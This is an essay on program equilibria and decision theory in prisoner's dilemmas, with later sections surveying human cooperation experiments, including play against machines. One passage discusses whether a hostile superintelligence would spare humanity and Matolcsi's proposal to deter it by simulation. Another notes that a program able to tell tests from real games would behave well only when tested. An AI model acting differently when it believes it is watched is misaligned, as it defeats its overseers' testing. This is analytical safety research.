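With the usual payoffs, an agent should cooperate with a given level if the next level up is more than half as common, because cooperating loses one point at that level and gains two at the next. PrudentBot never gets more than 1 point at levels above 0, so it does badly if higher levels are common. A defender of PrudentBot accepted this weakness, arguing that CooperateBots occur naturally and the higher levels probably don't. The critic replied that an agent facing a program at level 630 should seriously consider that it is being simulated by another program.

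Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence that programs like TitForTatBot can survive. In 955 of 1,000 runs from random starting populations, TitForTatBot ended up coexisting with FairBot and CooperateBot, since all three cooperate with one another. The surviving mixture varied with the starting population, and the researchers chose which programs to include, so the runs don't show how common such programs would be elsewhere.

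PrudentBot would get 3 against CooperateBot, 2 against FairBot and 1 against TitForTatBot, so it would do better than these three survivors only where CooperateBots outnumbered TitForTatBots.

### Programs that reward arbitrary behaviour

Some programs judge agents by behaviour that no person would care about. An example from Barasz and colleagues is TrollBot:

```
TrollBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot": cooperate
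    otherwise: defect
```

If TrollBots were common, a UDT agent would cooperate with DefectBot and defect against TrollBot. It would lose one point with each DefectBot by cooperating, but gain two with each TrollBot, provided PA could prove that the agent cooperated with DefectBot. The gains would outweigh the losses if TrollBots were more than half as common as DefectBots.

JustBot instead cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It acts as FairBot does against every modal agent, so no modal agent can exploit it. An agent that reads its code can do better by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, earning 2 and 3 respectively. JustBot isn't scripted, because its action depends on the agent's policy. But an agent that looked only at the current game would confuse it with CooperateBot, because JustBot's action doesn't depend on what the agent does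 in that game.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. However an agent treats CooperateBot, some opponent could therefore punish it. Some opponents might cooperate only with agents that exploit rocks. If these opponents make up a share *k* of the population, and also require agents to cooperate with them, cooperating with rocks is the better policy only if *j* > *s* + *k*.

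An agent with no information about such opponents might expect as many to reward a behaviour as to punish it, so that they roughly cancel out. Barasz and colleagues think nobody should expect to meet a naturally arising TrollBot or JustBot. They do expect programs that ignore predictions and programs that respond to how others would treat them, but they have no formal argument for this. People who dislike exploitation are more plausible judges than TrollBot because they have a recognizable motive.

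In one experiment, Duclaux and colleagues added two hostile programs to their original eight. One cooperated with every program except FairBot, so DefectBot could exploit it, but FairBot could not reach mutual cooperation with it. The share of starting populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. It returned to 100% when the researchers also added CIMCIC and a related program. CIMCIC plays much like FairBot, but the hostile program checked only for FairBot's code and so cooperated with CIMCIC.

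### The cost and difficulty of judging

Protecting rocks can lower the judge's payoff. When a judge meets PrudentBot, it defects because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects too, and each gets 1. FairBot and PrudentBot would cooperate with each other, and each would get 2. FairBot also cooperates with rocks, so it does as well against them as the judge does. In a population that contains PrudentBots, FairBots would therefore tend to replace judges.

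Judges can change a UDT agent's behaviour, because the agent takes them into account when it chooses its policy. But this mostly benefits the rocks, which get 2 instead of 0. A FairBot gets 2 from the UDT agent with or without judges. A judge must therefore care about the rocks or have some other reason to accept the loss from judging.

Philipps described a judge of this type in 1994, as a reply to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everybody else. Taken literally, this rule punishes those who exploit only unconditional cooperators and rewards straightforward maximizers, who exploit anyone they can. Philipps admits it seems unreasonably sweeping, but suggests that rules could specialize in suppressing particular other rules. They would then need support from the rest of the population to survive.

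Sparing people who don't bargain can also be advantageous when nobody punishes exploitation. Philipps cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, where customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price without haggling. A shop that overcharged anyone who didn't haggle would lose this advantage, because customers would have to spend time checking every price. Customers prefer a shop with a policy they can trust for their own sake, not to punish overcharging on behalf of the naive.

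Judges also have to find out how an agent treats rocks. Suppose a judge detects an exploiter with probability *x*, and otherwise assumes that the agent spares rocks. An agent can now exploit rocks and cooperate with judges, and its average payoff is

3*s* + 2(1 − *x*)*j*

In a population made up only of rocks (a share *s*) and judges (a share *j*), cooperating with everyone earns 2*s* + 2*j*. This is better than exploiting the rocks if 2*xj* > *s*, where *x* is the fraction of exploiters that judges detect. With 10% rocks and 90% judges, the judges have to detect only about one exploiter in 18. If judges barely outnumber rocks, they have to detect about half.

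Simulation makes some of this easier. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a program can simulate its opponent without analysing how it works. A judge could likewise run such a network against a simulated rock and see what it does. But as Duclaux and colleagues note, such testing deters bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish the tests from real games. If it can, it will cooperate with the simulated rock and exploit the real one.

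They also prove a more general result for games in which each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. The only pure-equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A judge that can't detect such a substitution can't reward agents for sparing rocks.

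### How much the judges can offer

Soares argues that judges are too rare to change the verdict in practice. The verdict depends on how much judges can offer the agent, so simply counting them can be misleading. In the 10/90 example, suppose that games with judges are worth only a tenth as much as games with rocks. Getting the judges to cooperate then gains an average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points, while cooperating with the rocks loses 0.1. The agent therefore defects, even though nine out of ten opponents are judges.

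In Soares's example of a released paperclip maximizer, humanity is like a rock that controls half of everything the machine could reach. Sharing would be worthwhile for the machine only if alien trading partners who objected to exploitation offered it more than that half is worth in paperclips. Soares doubts many aliens would object on principle, and thinks those who did probably couldn't offer enough.

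Several commenters questioned this estimate. One argued that Soares had shown only that the machine wouldn't give up half the universe. Keeping humanity alive might take as little as a millionth or a trillionth of its resources, in which case the judges would need to offer much less in return. Another doubted that any human could confidently estimate how much aliens would offer. They might offer many universes' worth of goods by the machine's standards if its goals take few resources to meet, or very little if nearly all of those goals compete with their own.

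In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes a way to create judges deliberately. If humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, it could later simulate many societies that are about to build AI. Whenever a hostile AI took over one of these simulations but left the humans on Earth unharmed, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. An AI that harmed the humans would get at most a server to run on. For a paperclip maximizer that might be in such a simulation, sparing the humans would lose it one planet if its world is real and gain it ten if its world is simulated. If it values planets equally, sparing them is the better choice when it puts the probability of being in such a simulation above 1/11.

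Soares expects a superintelligence to recognize the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. Matolcsi's proposal therefore requires the AI to commit itself to sparing humans before it is intelligent enough to tell whether its world is real. A UDT agent with a suitable prior wouldn't need to commit itself in advance. It would keep to the policy even after learning that its world was real, just as it cooperates with the rock after learning that its opponent isn't a judge.

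Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about how likely such simulations are. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares suggests that humanity's failure may already be nearly certain. He argues that if success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the few civilizations that succeeded could hardly secure a single star for those that failed, even if they used all their resources. They would also have to guess what the hostile AI wanted, and might prefer to use their resources for something else. Matolcsi thinks the odds of success are much better, and adds that simulators could observe what each AI wanted. He also expects that at least some people, including himself, would be willing to give up resources for this purpose.

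## Agents that are scripted because of how others respond

A scripted opponent's move doesn't depend on the agent's policy, but whether the agent meets that opponent might. Someone who expects to profit from agents that cooperate with strangers could build a program that always defects. Someone else could build a program that always cooperates, but only if they expect others to treat it well. In both cases, the agent's policy affects which opponents it meets, even without a judge who punishes or rewards past behaviour. A UDT agent takes this effect into account even when it can no longer change what the opponent in front of it will do.

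### A few defectors among many UDT agents

Suppose 99% of a population follow UDT and 1% always defect. They play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners and cannot tell each other apart. If the UDT agents cooperate, each averages 2 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 1.98 points. If their shared procedure returns "defect", everyone defects and gets 1 point. The UDT agents therefore cooperate, and each defector averages 3 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 2.98 points.

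A critic of UDT used this example, with CDT agents as the defectors, to argue that CDT can do better even when nobody reads anyone's mind. In a similar example, a child is born into each of two universes full of TDT agents. The child who follows TDT gets 2 in every game, while the other, who has a mutation that makes him follow CDT, gets 3.

The arithmetic is right, and a UDT agent that malfunctioned and defected would also get 2.98. But a working UDT agent can't defect while the other UDT agents cooperate, because its procedure also determines what they do. It can get 1.98 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. As in other populations where players can't identify their opponents, the UDT agents cooperate as long as scripted players are a minority. If a share *d* always defects, the UDT agents get 2(1 − *d*) and the defectors get 3 − 2*d*, always one point more.

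The defectors have this advantage because they are anonymous. If the players could recognize each other, the UDT agents would cooperate only among themselves. They would average 1.99, and the defectors would get 1.

### Where the defectors came from

One of UDT's defenders replied that defectors who arise by chance are like rocks, in that no policy would make them rarer. Each UDT agent loses 0.02 points to them on average. The defender distinguished these from defectors that someone put there after calculating that UDT agents would cooperate, and compared the second case to an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, so a player known to accept anything will receive low offers.

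Suppose a maker gives up 2 points to build each defector. After subtracting those points, the maker gains 0.98 if the UDT agents cooperate and loses 1 if they defect. The agents could adopt a policy of defecting against everyone whenever the population contains defectors built for profit. If the makers predict this, they build none, and the agents get 2 instead of 1.98. To follow this policy, the agents need to know whether such defectors are present, but not which players they are.

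This policy is expensive if it fails to deter the makers, because the agents then get 1. Let *t* be the probability that it works. It earns an average of 2*t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 + *t*, compared with 2(1 − *d*) for cooperating regardless, so it is better only if

*t* > 1 − 2*d*

Deterrence has to work with a probability above 98% if the makers would supply 1% of the population, but only above 40% if they would supply 30%. The makers' motive therefore gives UDT agents a reason to defect, but a weak one when there are few defectors.

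In a puzzle from an early discussion of TDT, an organiser has created some agents that run TDT and cannot modify themselves, and invites a designer to add one more. The existing agents read the newcomer's code. Two players, chosen at random, then play without knowing whom they face. The original puzzle had two existing agents and different payoffs, but with the usual payoffs it needs at least three. If there are three and the designer submits a defector, each TDT agent has a 2/3 chance of facing another TDT agent. Cooperating is then worth 4/3 and defecting is worth 1, so the TDT agents cooperate. The defector gets 3 when it plays, while a newcomer that ran TDT would get only 2. The designer therefore does better by submitting the defector, even if she follows TDT herself.

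One reply was that the TDT agents might defect whenever the newcomer is a defector, to give the designer a reason to submit something else. But the designer might submit a defector anyway, and the TDT agents would then get a payoff of 1 instead of 4/3. The outcome depends on whose policy adapts to whose, and both sides of the discussion regarded this as an open problem.

Another reply was to ask how the TDT agents came to exist if designers should always submit a defector. If all designers reason this way, they all submit defectors and get 1 each. A designer does better only if her reasons are unusual, and she can't make them unusual on purpose because other designers have the same motive to try.

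### Amending the comparison with the weather

These cases limit the argument that a scripted agent is part of the environment, like the weather. An agent that is already scripted will follow its script whatever others decide next, but the number of such agents depends on how others tend to respond to them, just as the number of mice in a kitchen depends on whether the householder tends to leave crumbs out.

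UDT needs no change, because the histories it weighs for each policy already include how each opponent came to be there. An agent that updates on meeting an opponent takes the opponent's existence as given, so it ignores how its policy might have affected that existence. A UDT agent has to consider whether its policy affects the opponent's presence as well as the opponent's move.

### Cooperators made in the hope of good treatment

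The same reasoning can lead an agent to cooperate with a CooperateBot. Suppose a share *h* of the CooperateBots the agent might meet have makers who predict its policy and would build a DefectBot instead if that policy were to defect against CooperateBots. The other CooperateBots arise by chance, and the agent can't tell which are which. If its policy is to cooperate, it gets 2 from each bot. If its policy is to defect, it gets 3 from the bots that arose by chance and 1 from the DefectBots that replace the rest, an average of 3 − 2*h*. Cooperating is better if *h* is greater than 1/2.

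This is the usual threshold for dependence, since *h* is how much the chance of meeting a cooperator varies with the agent's policy, even though each bot's own move is fixed. If the makers would otherwise have built nothing, leaving the agent with no game and no points, the threshold falls to 1/3.

A maker's bot is safe only if she can predict how others will treat it and would withhold it if they meant to exploit it. If she would build it however UDT agents treat it, its presence doesn't depend on their policy, and they exploit it whatever she hopes. She is then in the same position as the woman in Soares's example who releases the paperclip maximizer either way.

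A maker who can predict this much might be able to build something safer, such as FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but exploits CooperateBot. The maker would prefer CooperateBot only if a conditional program took too much computation to run, or if its proof search would fail against its likely opponents. This makes it less likely that most CooperateBots have protective makers.

An agent can also become scripted after a period of responding to others. For example, a program might simulate its partners for a hundred games and, if none of them would exploit it, replace its own code with CooperateBot's to save computing power. From then on it cooperates with everyone. A UDT agent that meets it later can gain a point by defecting, but if the agent's policy were to exploit such programs, the program might never have replaced its code. If the agent would then have faced a program that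 defects against it, the agent does better by cooperating and getting 2 points.

### The number game

The agent's skill at prediction can also give an opponent a reason to act as if scripted. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can fully simulate the human.

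The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, because against a 9, writing 1 earns a dollar and every other number earns nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable because the better predictor ends up with less money, as if the human's ignorance gave her an "epistemic high ground".

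The human doesn't need a perfect predictor for this. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a smaller version in which the numbers must add up to 3 or less, so the serious options are 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns a dollar whether the other player writes 1 or 2. Writing 2 earns two dollars if the other player foresees it and writes 1, and nothing otherwise, so 2 is the better choice if the other player predicts correctly more than half the time.

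A commenter pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to a player who demands more is to accept less. Another said that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Someone objected that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. Someone also noted that this result doesn't require a remarkable predictor, since a player can achieve it by showing their number and leaving the room.

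The human in Slepnev's game hasn't left the room, though, and could still write 5. The agent treats her number as settled because it has already worked out what she will write. The same thing can happen in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that reason similarly but aren't copies. Suppose one has enough computing power to simulate the other completely. Once it knows the other's move, it may conclude that its own choice can't affect that move, and defect. The weaker agent expects this and defects too. Each gets 1, although they might have cooperated if the stronger agent had stopped calculating earlier.

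The UDT agent might do better in the number game with a policy of writing 5 against anyone who would write 9. Suppose a share *x* of the people it meets would write 5 if they expected this, while the others would write 9 regardless. Giving way to everybody earns 1, because even the responsive people then write 9. Refusing earns 5*x* on average, which is better if *x* is greater than 1/5. The human in the story seems responsive, since she writes 9 only because she believes UDT gives way.

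But to choose this policy, the agent has to work out what the human would have written if UDT recommended refusing. A proof-based agent can't easily evaluate this logical counterfactual, because if it can simulate her, it can prove that she writes 9.

### How giving way rewards fixed opponents

*Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a mathematical folk tale, puts the number game in a population where players with higher payoffs leave more descendants. At first everyone follows CDT, writes 5 and earns 5. Then "9-bots" arrive, which always write 9. The CDT players recognize them and write 1 because that is the best reply.

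If CDT players make up a share *c* of the population, they average 5*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c*. The 9-bots get 9 from each CDT player and nothing from each other, so they average 9*c*. They spread until the two averages are equal, at *c* = 1/5, when everyone averages 1.8. Although each CDT player made the best available reply in every game, their average fell from 5, when the whole population was CDT, to 1.8. A commenter asked where the 9-bots could have come from, because they can survive only among players who give way, and a group of them living alone would have earned nothing and died out.

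Committing to a fixed move now works so well that others imitate it. In the story, one player starts telling CDT players that she will write 9, while still writing 1 against 9-bots. She averages 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If she refused to give way to the 9-bots, she would average 1.8 like everyone else, so she gains nothing by refusing while she is the only player doing this.

Refusing becomes more attractive once her descendants are common. Suppose they make up half the population and 9-bots the other half. If the descendants write 5 with one another and give way to the 9-bots, they average 3 and the 9-bots average 4.5. If they refuse, they average 2.5, but the 9-bots get nothing and leave no descendants, so everyone remaining then earns 5. A player therefore refuses if she cares about later generations and gives way if she cares only about the current one. Commenters noted that CDT players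 with the same long-term goal could also refuse, so this solution isn't unique to UDT.

### The three-agent paradox

TDT and UDT agents that recognize DefectBots lose little to them in the prisoner's dilemma. Patrick LaVictoire showed in 2011 that this protection can fail in a three-player game.

An organiser repeatedly picks three agents at random from a population, shows each the others' source code, and privately asks each to cooperate or defect. An agent that defects gets two children. An agent that cooperates gives three children to each of the other two and none to itself. The children join the population and follow their parent's decision theory, but the parents don't return. Each agent cares only about how many children it has.

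A TDT agent knows that any other TDT agent in its group will make the same choice. Its options are therefore:

| The other two agents | Children if TDT cooperates | Children if TDT defects |
|---|---|---|
| Two DefectBots | 0 | 2 |
| One TDT agent, one DefectBot | 3 | 2 |
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 |
| One TDT agent, one CooperateBot | 6 | 5 |
| Two CooperateBots | 6 | 8 |

Two TDT agents grouped with a DefectBot cooperate, even though they know exactly what it is. Cooperating benefits both of the other players, so the TDT agents can't help each other without also helping the DefectBot. They get three children each, while the DefectBot gets eight, three from each of them plus its own two. A CDT agent always defects in this game, so it exploits them in the same way.

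*Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* calculates how the mix of agents in a population changes over time. If half the population are TDT agents and half are DefectBots, each side gains an average of 5.25 children per round. The side in the minority grows proportionally faster, so the population settles at half and half. A TDT agent then has 3.5 children on average, compared with 6 in a population without DefectBots. If defecting gives an agent 200 and cooperating gives each of the others 201, DefectBots end up outnumbering TDT agents 100 to 1.

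TDT agents do even worse against CliqueBots, which in this game cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots. From any starting mixture of the three types, CliqueBots eventually take over. They have six children each in groups made up only of CliqueBots, and eight when grouped with two TDT agents.

LaVictoire argues in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* that the paradox arises because the agents are told to care only about their immediate children but are then judged by their long-term success. Agents that cared about distant descendants would cooperate only if both of the others ran TDT, and would crowd out the DefectBots. The paradox also depends on the payoffs being children. If the organiser handed out utility instead, helping a DefectBot in order to get 3 instead of 2 would be the best choice in the long run too.

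Douglas Knight objected that even the short-sighted calculation was incomplete. An agent that the organiser picks in a later round meets a population shaped by earlier TDT agents that followed the same policy. If that policy lets DefectBots thrive, the agent is more likely to face two of them. The original solution had treated the other two players as given, which is the same mistake as assuming that a scripted opponent's presence doesn't depend on the agent's policy. LaVictoire conceded that the simple calculation wasn't enough.

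Adding CooperateBots helps the TDT agents. When two TDT agents meet a CooperateBot, all three cooperate and have six children each. Two CliqueBots that meet a CooperateBot defect and have five each. The TDT agents cooperate with the CooperateBot only because each would lose the other's help by defecting. A TDT agent that meets two CooperateBots defects and has eight children.

This gives TDT an advantage in groups that contain a CooperateBot, but the final outcome depends on the agents' goals. If the TDT agents care only about their immediate children, LaVictoire expected the CooperateBots to disappear first and the TDT agents after them. If they care about later generations, they can refuse to help DefectBots and CliqueBots while still cooperating in groups of two TDT agents and a CooperateBot. They would then outnumber the CliqueBots by the time the CooperateBots were gone. In *Consequentialism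 Need Not Be Nearsighted*, LaVictoire also notes that CliqueBots are at a disadvantage in a more mixed population because they are hostile to every other decision theory.

Agents that took account of whom they would meet might also preserve CooperateBots in order to exploit them. One commenter suggested that TDT agents might in effect farm CooperateBots, keeping their own numbers low so that each agent would have more of them to exploit. The commenter hadn't checked the example carefully, but it fits the payoffs, since the eight children from exploiting CooperateBots are more than an agent can get from two of its own kind.

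### Two agents that both want to commit first

In Chicken and the number game, an agent gains by settling its policy early enough for the other player to adapt to it. A UDT agent can gain this way against an opponent that makes the best reply. In Chicken, the UDT agent can drive straight on, or refuse to swerve for anyone who tries to bully it. But if two UDT agents both settle on writing 9 in the number game, neither gets anything.

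The researcher who wants game theory to be an application of ordinary decision theory regards this as a flaw in the idea behind UDT. Each agent wants to know how the other will respond to every policy it might adopt, and to choose before the other does in the order of reasoning, even if they act at the same moment or never meet. Two such agents have to choose without seeing each other's choice, and each has an incentive to decide earlier, on less information. A policy is also harder to work out than a single action, so they make a more complicated decision with less thought.

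Exact copies avoid this problem because they start from the same prior and go through the same steps, but other pairs of UDT agents may not share a prior. The researcher compares UDT to moral theories in which people choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. A single agent can coordinate with itself this way because it is always behind the same veil. Two agents each have their own veil, and neither can find out what the other's is like without looking out from behind its own.

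Players who meet repeatedly can learn what to expect from each other, and the researcher suspects that reasoning about another player always involves something similar, at least in imagination. On this view, FairBot resembles a player in an imaginary repeated game who cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. But repeated games have many equilibria, including some that are bad for everyone, and learning which one the players are in requires the kind of updating that UDT was designed to avoid.

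One respondent argued that no player can do best in every multiplayer game, because the best policy always depends on who else is playing. The respondent thought that UDT solves part of the problem and that researchers should try to extend that part by working on small, precise examples. The researcher agreed that no policy works against everyone, but wanted an account of how players should form their expectations of each other. A single agent unsure about its surroundings can at least identify the best action given its uncertainty, and game theory offers no equally satisfying answer for several players.

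Another response was that any decision theory may have flaws that other agents could exploit, including in how quickly it makes commitments. A powerful agent should therefore work on finding a better theory before relying heavily on its current one.

An earlier discussion of TDT suggested that if both agents want to go first, neither will succeed, and that agents should respond to offers but not to threats. An agent known to ignore threats gives others no reason to make them. In the number game, such an agent would accept an even split and refuse a demand for 9. This rule works only if both agents agree on what counts as a threat, and agents with different priors might disagree about a demand for 6.

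The researcher still thinks UDT is right about many single-agent problems, and proposes that agents could learn to act as UDT recommends instead of starting from a fixed prior. Agents that had learned from the same world might then have similar enough veils to coordinate, though the researcher is unsure whether this would work.

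## What the cooperation of norm-following people depends on

People often cooperate with strangers to follow a social norm. Whether such a person cooperates depends on many things, including what she expects of other people and what she knows about her partner. She can still look like a CooperateBot, since she may well cooperate with someone who is about to defect. A UDT agent that meets her needs to know whether her cooperation also depends on the agent's own choice.

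### What a social norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, explains norms by the expectations and preferences of the people who follow them. The definition, in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, concerns a rule of behaviour, a population, and a type of situation in which people's interests conflict but all could gain. The rule is a social norm if enough people know that it applies to such situations and prefer to follow it there on two conditions:

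- **Empirical expectations:** they believe that enough others follow the rule in such situations.
- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them.

How many others are "enough" varies from person to person. The beliefs don't have to be true. If most women in a community dislike wearing a veil but each thinks the others approve of it, all of them may keep wearing it.

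Following a social norm often means giving something up. This differs from following a convention, such as driving on the right, because a driver who expects everyone else to keep right wants to do the same. People may even avoid situations where a norm applies. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would later have to repay.

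In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a norm changes how a person ranks the four outcomes. *The Rules We Live By* compares her ranking with those of people who have other motives:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrowly selfish person** | Exploiting | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being exploited |
| **Norm follower** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Exploiting | Being exploited |
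| **Benevolent person** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being exploited | Exploiting |
| **Pure altruist with a selfish partner** | Being exploited | Both cooperate | Both defect | Exploiting |

The norm follower has this ranking only while both of her expectations hold. Suppose her reluctance to break the norm then lowers her payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 0.5. If her partner cooperates with probability *x*, she gets 2*x* for cooperating and 0.5*x* + (1 − *x*) for defecting, so she cooperates if *x* is more than 0.4. If she stops expecting people to follow the norm, she no longer minds breaking it, so her payoffs return to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and she defects.

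People can follow a norm without working out what they expect of others. Bicchieri argues that they usually follow norms automatically, after something reminds them of similar situations. Their expectations may become apparent only when someone violates those expectations. A habitually truthful person may never have considered what he would do among systematic liars, yet may stop telling the truth once he is among them.

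### Habit, altruism and fear of punishment

One can tell a norm follower from other cooperators by asking what would make her stop cooperating. People who brush their teeth every morning would continue even if everyone else stopped, so brushing is a habit, not a social norm. A pure altruist with the ranking in the table cooperates whether or not her partner does. A benevolent person is harder to distinguish from a norm follower, because both want to cooperate with cooperators. But the benevolent person would rather be exploited than exploit someone, and her concern tends to weaken with strangers.

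Some people follow a norm only because they fear punishment, and they may break it when nobody is watching. Others follow it even then, because they accept that other people are entitled to expect it of them.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested whether people need such incentives at all. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The rule, stated in the instructions, was to wait for the green light, but participants could go through on red. Waiting cost them about half of their money. They were anonymous and alone, and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

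Of the 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, and 58% of them waited. Gächter and colleagues attribute most of this conformity to social expectations and to unconditional respect for rules. Adding penalties, or consequences for other people, increased conformity further.

The people with unconditional respect for rules are closer to CooperateBot than to Bicchieri's norm follower, because they would obey the rules no matter what others did. But nobody can exploit a person who waits at a pointless traffic light, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would keep cooperating with partners who defect.

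### How people respond to one another

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* with a public goods game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one. But if all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

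Each participant filled in a table stating how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. One member of each group, chosen at random, then contributed what her table said, so the answers could affect real payments. The groups played only once, which ruled out building a reputation. The 44 students fell into these types:

| Type | People | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
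| Conditional cooperators | 22 | Rose with the others' average |
| Free riders | 13 | Always zero |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Rose with the others' average up to about half, then fell |
| Other | 3 | One always gave a single token, and two had no clear pattern |

None of the 44 resembled CooperateBot. The only person who gave a fixed positive amount gave one token out of 20. Even the conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others' average, and only four matched it exactly.

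This bias may explain why contributions usually decline when groups play the game repeatedly. If many people want to give slightly less than the average of what others give, the average falls each round, and they give even less in the next. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to this imperfect conditional cooperation.

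In a simultaneous game, people have to act on what they expect others to do. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had 100 people play an anonymous one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another person, with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0 points. Forty-nine cooperated. Of the 59 who expected their partner to cooperate, 42 cooperated (71%), compared with 7 of the other 41 (17%). Some of this difference may arise because people inclined to cooperate assume that others are like them. The students' contribution tables avoid this problem because the students gave a response to each level of contribution.

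Knowing the other player's move can also reduce cooperation. In a 1992 experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that people cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they did, whichever move it was. Some defected against both known cooperators and known defectors but cooperated when they didn't know the move. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people may act as if their choice could still influence the other player's, even though they don't believe it can.

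People behaved differently in Karpus and colleagues' Trust game. The first player could end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself alone. Second players therefore knew that their partners had cooperated, yet 75% cooperated in return. One difference is that the first player had openly taken a risk by trusting the second.

Societies differ in how much cooperation people expect. *What Is the Role of Culture in Bounded Rationality?* (Henrich, Young and colleagues, 1999) describes results from the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon. In the ultimatum game, Machiguenga proposers offered 26% of the money on average, and their most common offer was 15%. In industrial societies, the average was about 44% and the most common offer was half. In a common-pool game, the Machiguenga contributed 20% on average, and their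 most common contribution was nothing. Averages in the United States were 40% to 60%.

Researchers also compared eastern and western Germans in a game where each of three players had a two-thirds chance of winning ten marks. Players decided beforehand how much they would give to any losers if they won. Eastern Germans gave much less and expected others to give less. In each region, average expectations matched average gifts. Henrich and colleagues note that a simple rule such as "give half" can work well where other people follow a matching rule. An agent can't assume that people who cooperate under one society's norms will also cooperate under another's.

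### How people treat machines

Many people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine. Karpus and colleagues investigated whether this is because people expect machines to defect or because they mind less about exploiting them. Participants played one-shot games with either another person or an AI whose choices imitated those of human players. The table gives the percentage who cooperated.

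| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Trust, after the partner has cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, after the partner has taken a risk with nothing to gain | 43% | 22% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Expectations don't explain these differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% expected a human partner to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to, but that difference could easily be chance. In the Trust game, second players expected slightly more cooperation from the AI. But people who exploited a kind AI in the Reciprocity game reported much less guilt than people who exploited a kind human. The small gap in the stag hunt was not statistically significant. Players in that game had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator, since defecting would earn them less than cooperating.

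Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe such cases as reciprocity with unequal obligations, in which people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. They also discuss an experiment in which bots got more cooperation from people than other humans did, but lost this advantage when the experimenters revealed that they were bots.

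People might cooperate less with a machine because it is a machine or because of how it plays. To separate these effects, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, had 1,847 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a person, an algorithm that copied human play, or one that had learned to maximize its own payoff. Participants knew which kind they faced. When games were likely to be short, 47% cooperated in the first round with a person, 28% with the imitator and 9% with the maximizer. The imitator behaved like the human partners, so the drop from 47% to 28% reflects what people thought of it. The maximizer always defected in the first round of these games, and people had time to learn this.

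In longer games the maximizer always opened with cooperation, but only about 57% of the people facing it did the same, compared with 77% when their partner was human. The people facing the maximizer averaged 87 points a round, while it averaged 56, so they benefited from its cooperation.

In these experiments, participants still had to guess what the machine would do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, instead told participants exactly how their robot opponent worked. It used the "Grim" strategy, cooperating until the other player defected and then defecting for the rest of the game. With the experiment's payoffs, the best plan was to cooperate in every round if the chance of another round was above 50%, and otherwise to defect in every round.

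People responded to this, but not very accurately. About 10% of students and 26% of online workers cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 10%, and about three quarters of both groups did when it was 70%. Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice every time. About half of each group cooperated at least once after triggering the robot's permanent defection, even though this could only lose them points.

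Duffy and colleagues attribute the errors to inattention, which leads people to rely on habits from outside the laboratory. They doubt that participants were being kind to a computer. People who scored better on a test of careful reasoning made fewer of these errors. The same habits might make some people cooperate with a CooperateBot even if they understood its code and didn't care about the bot.

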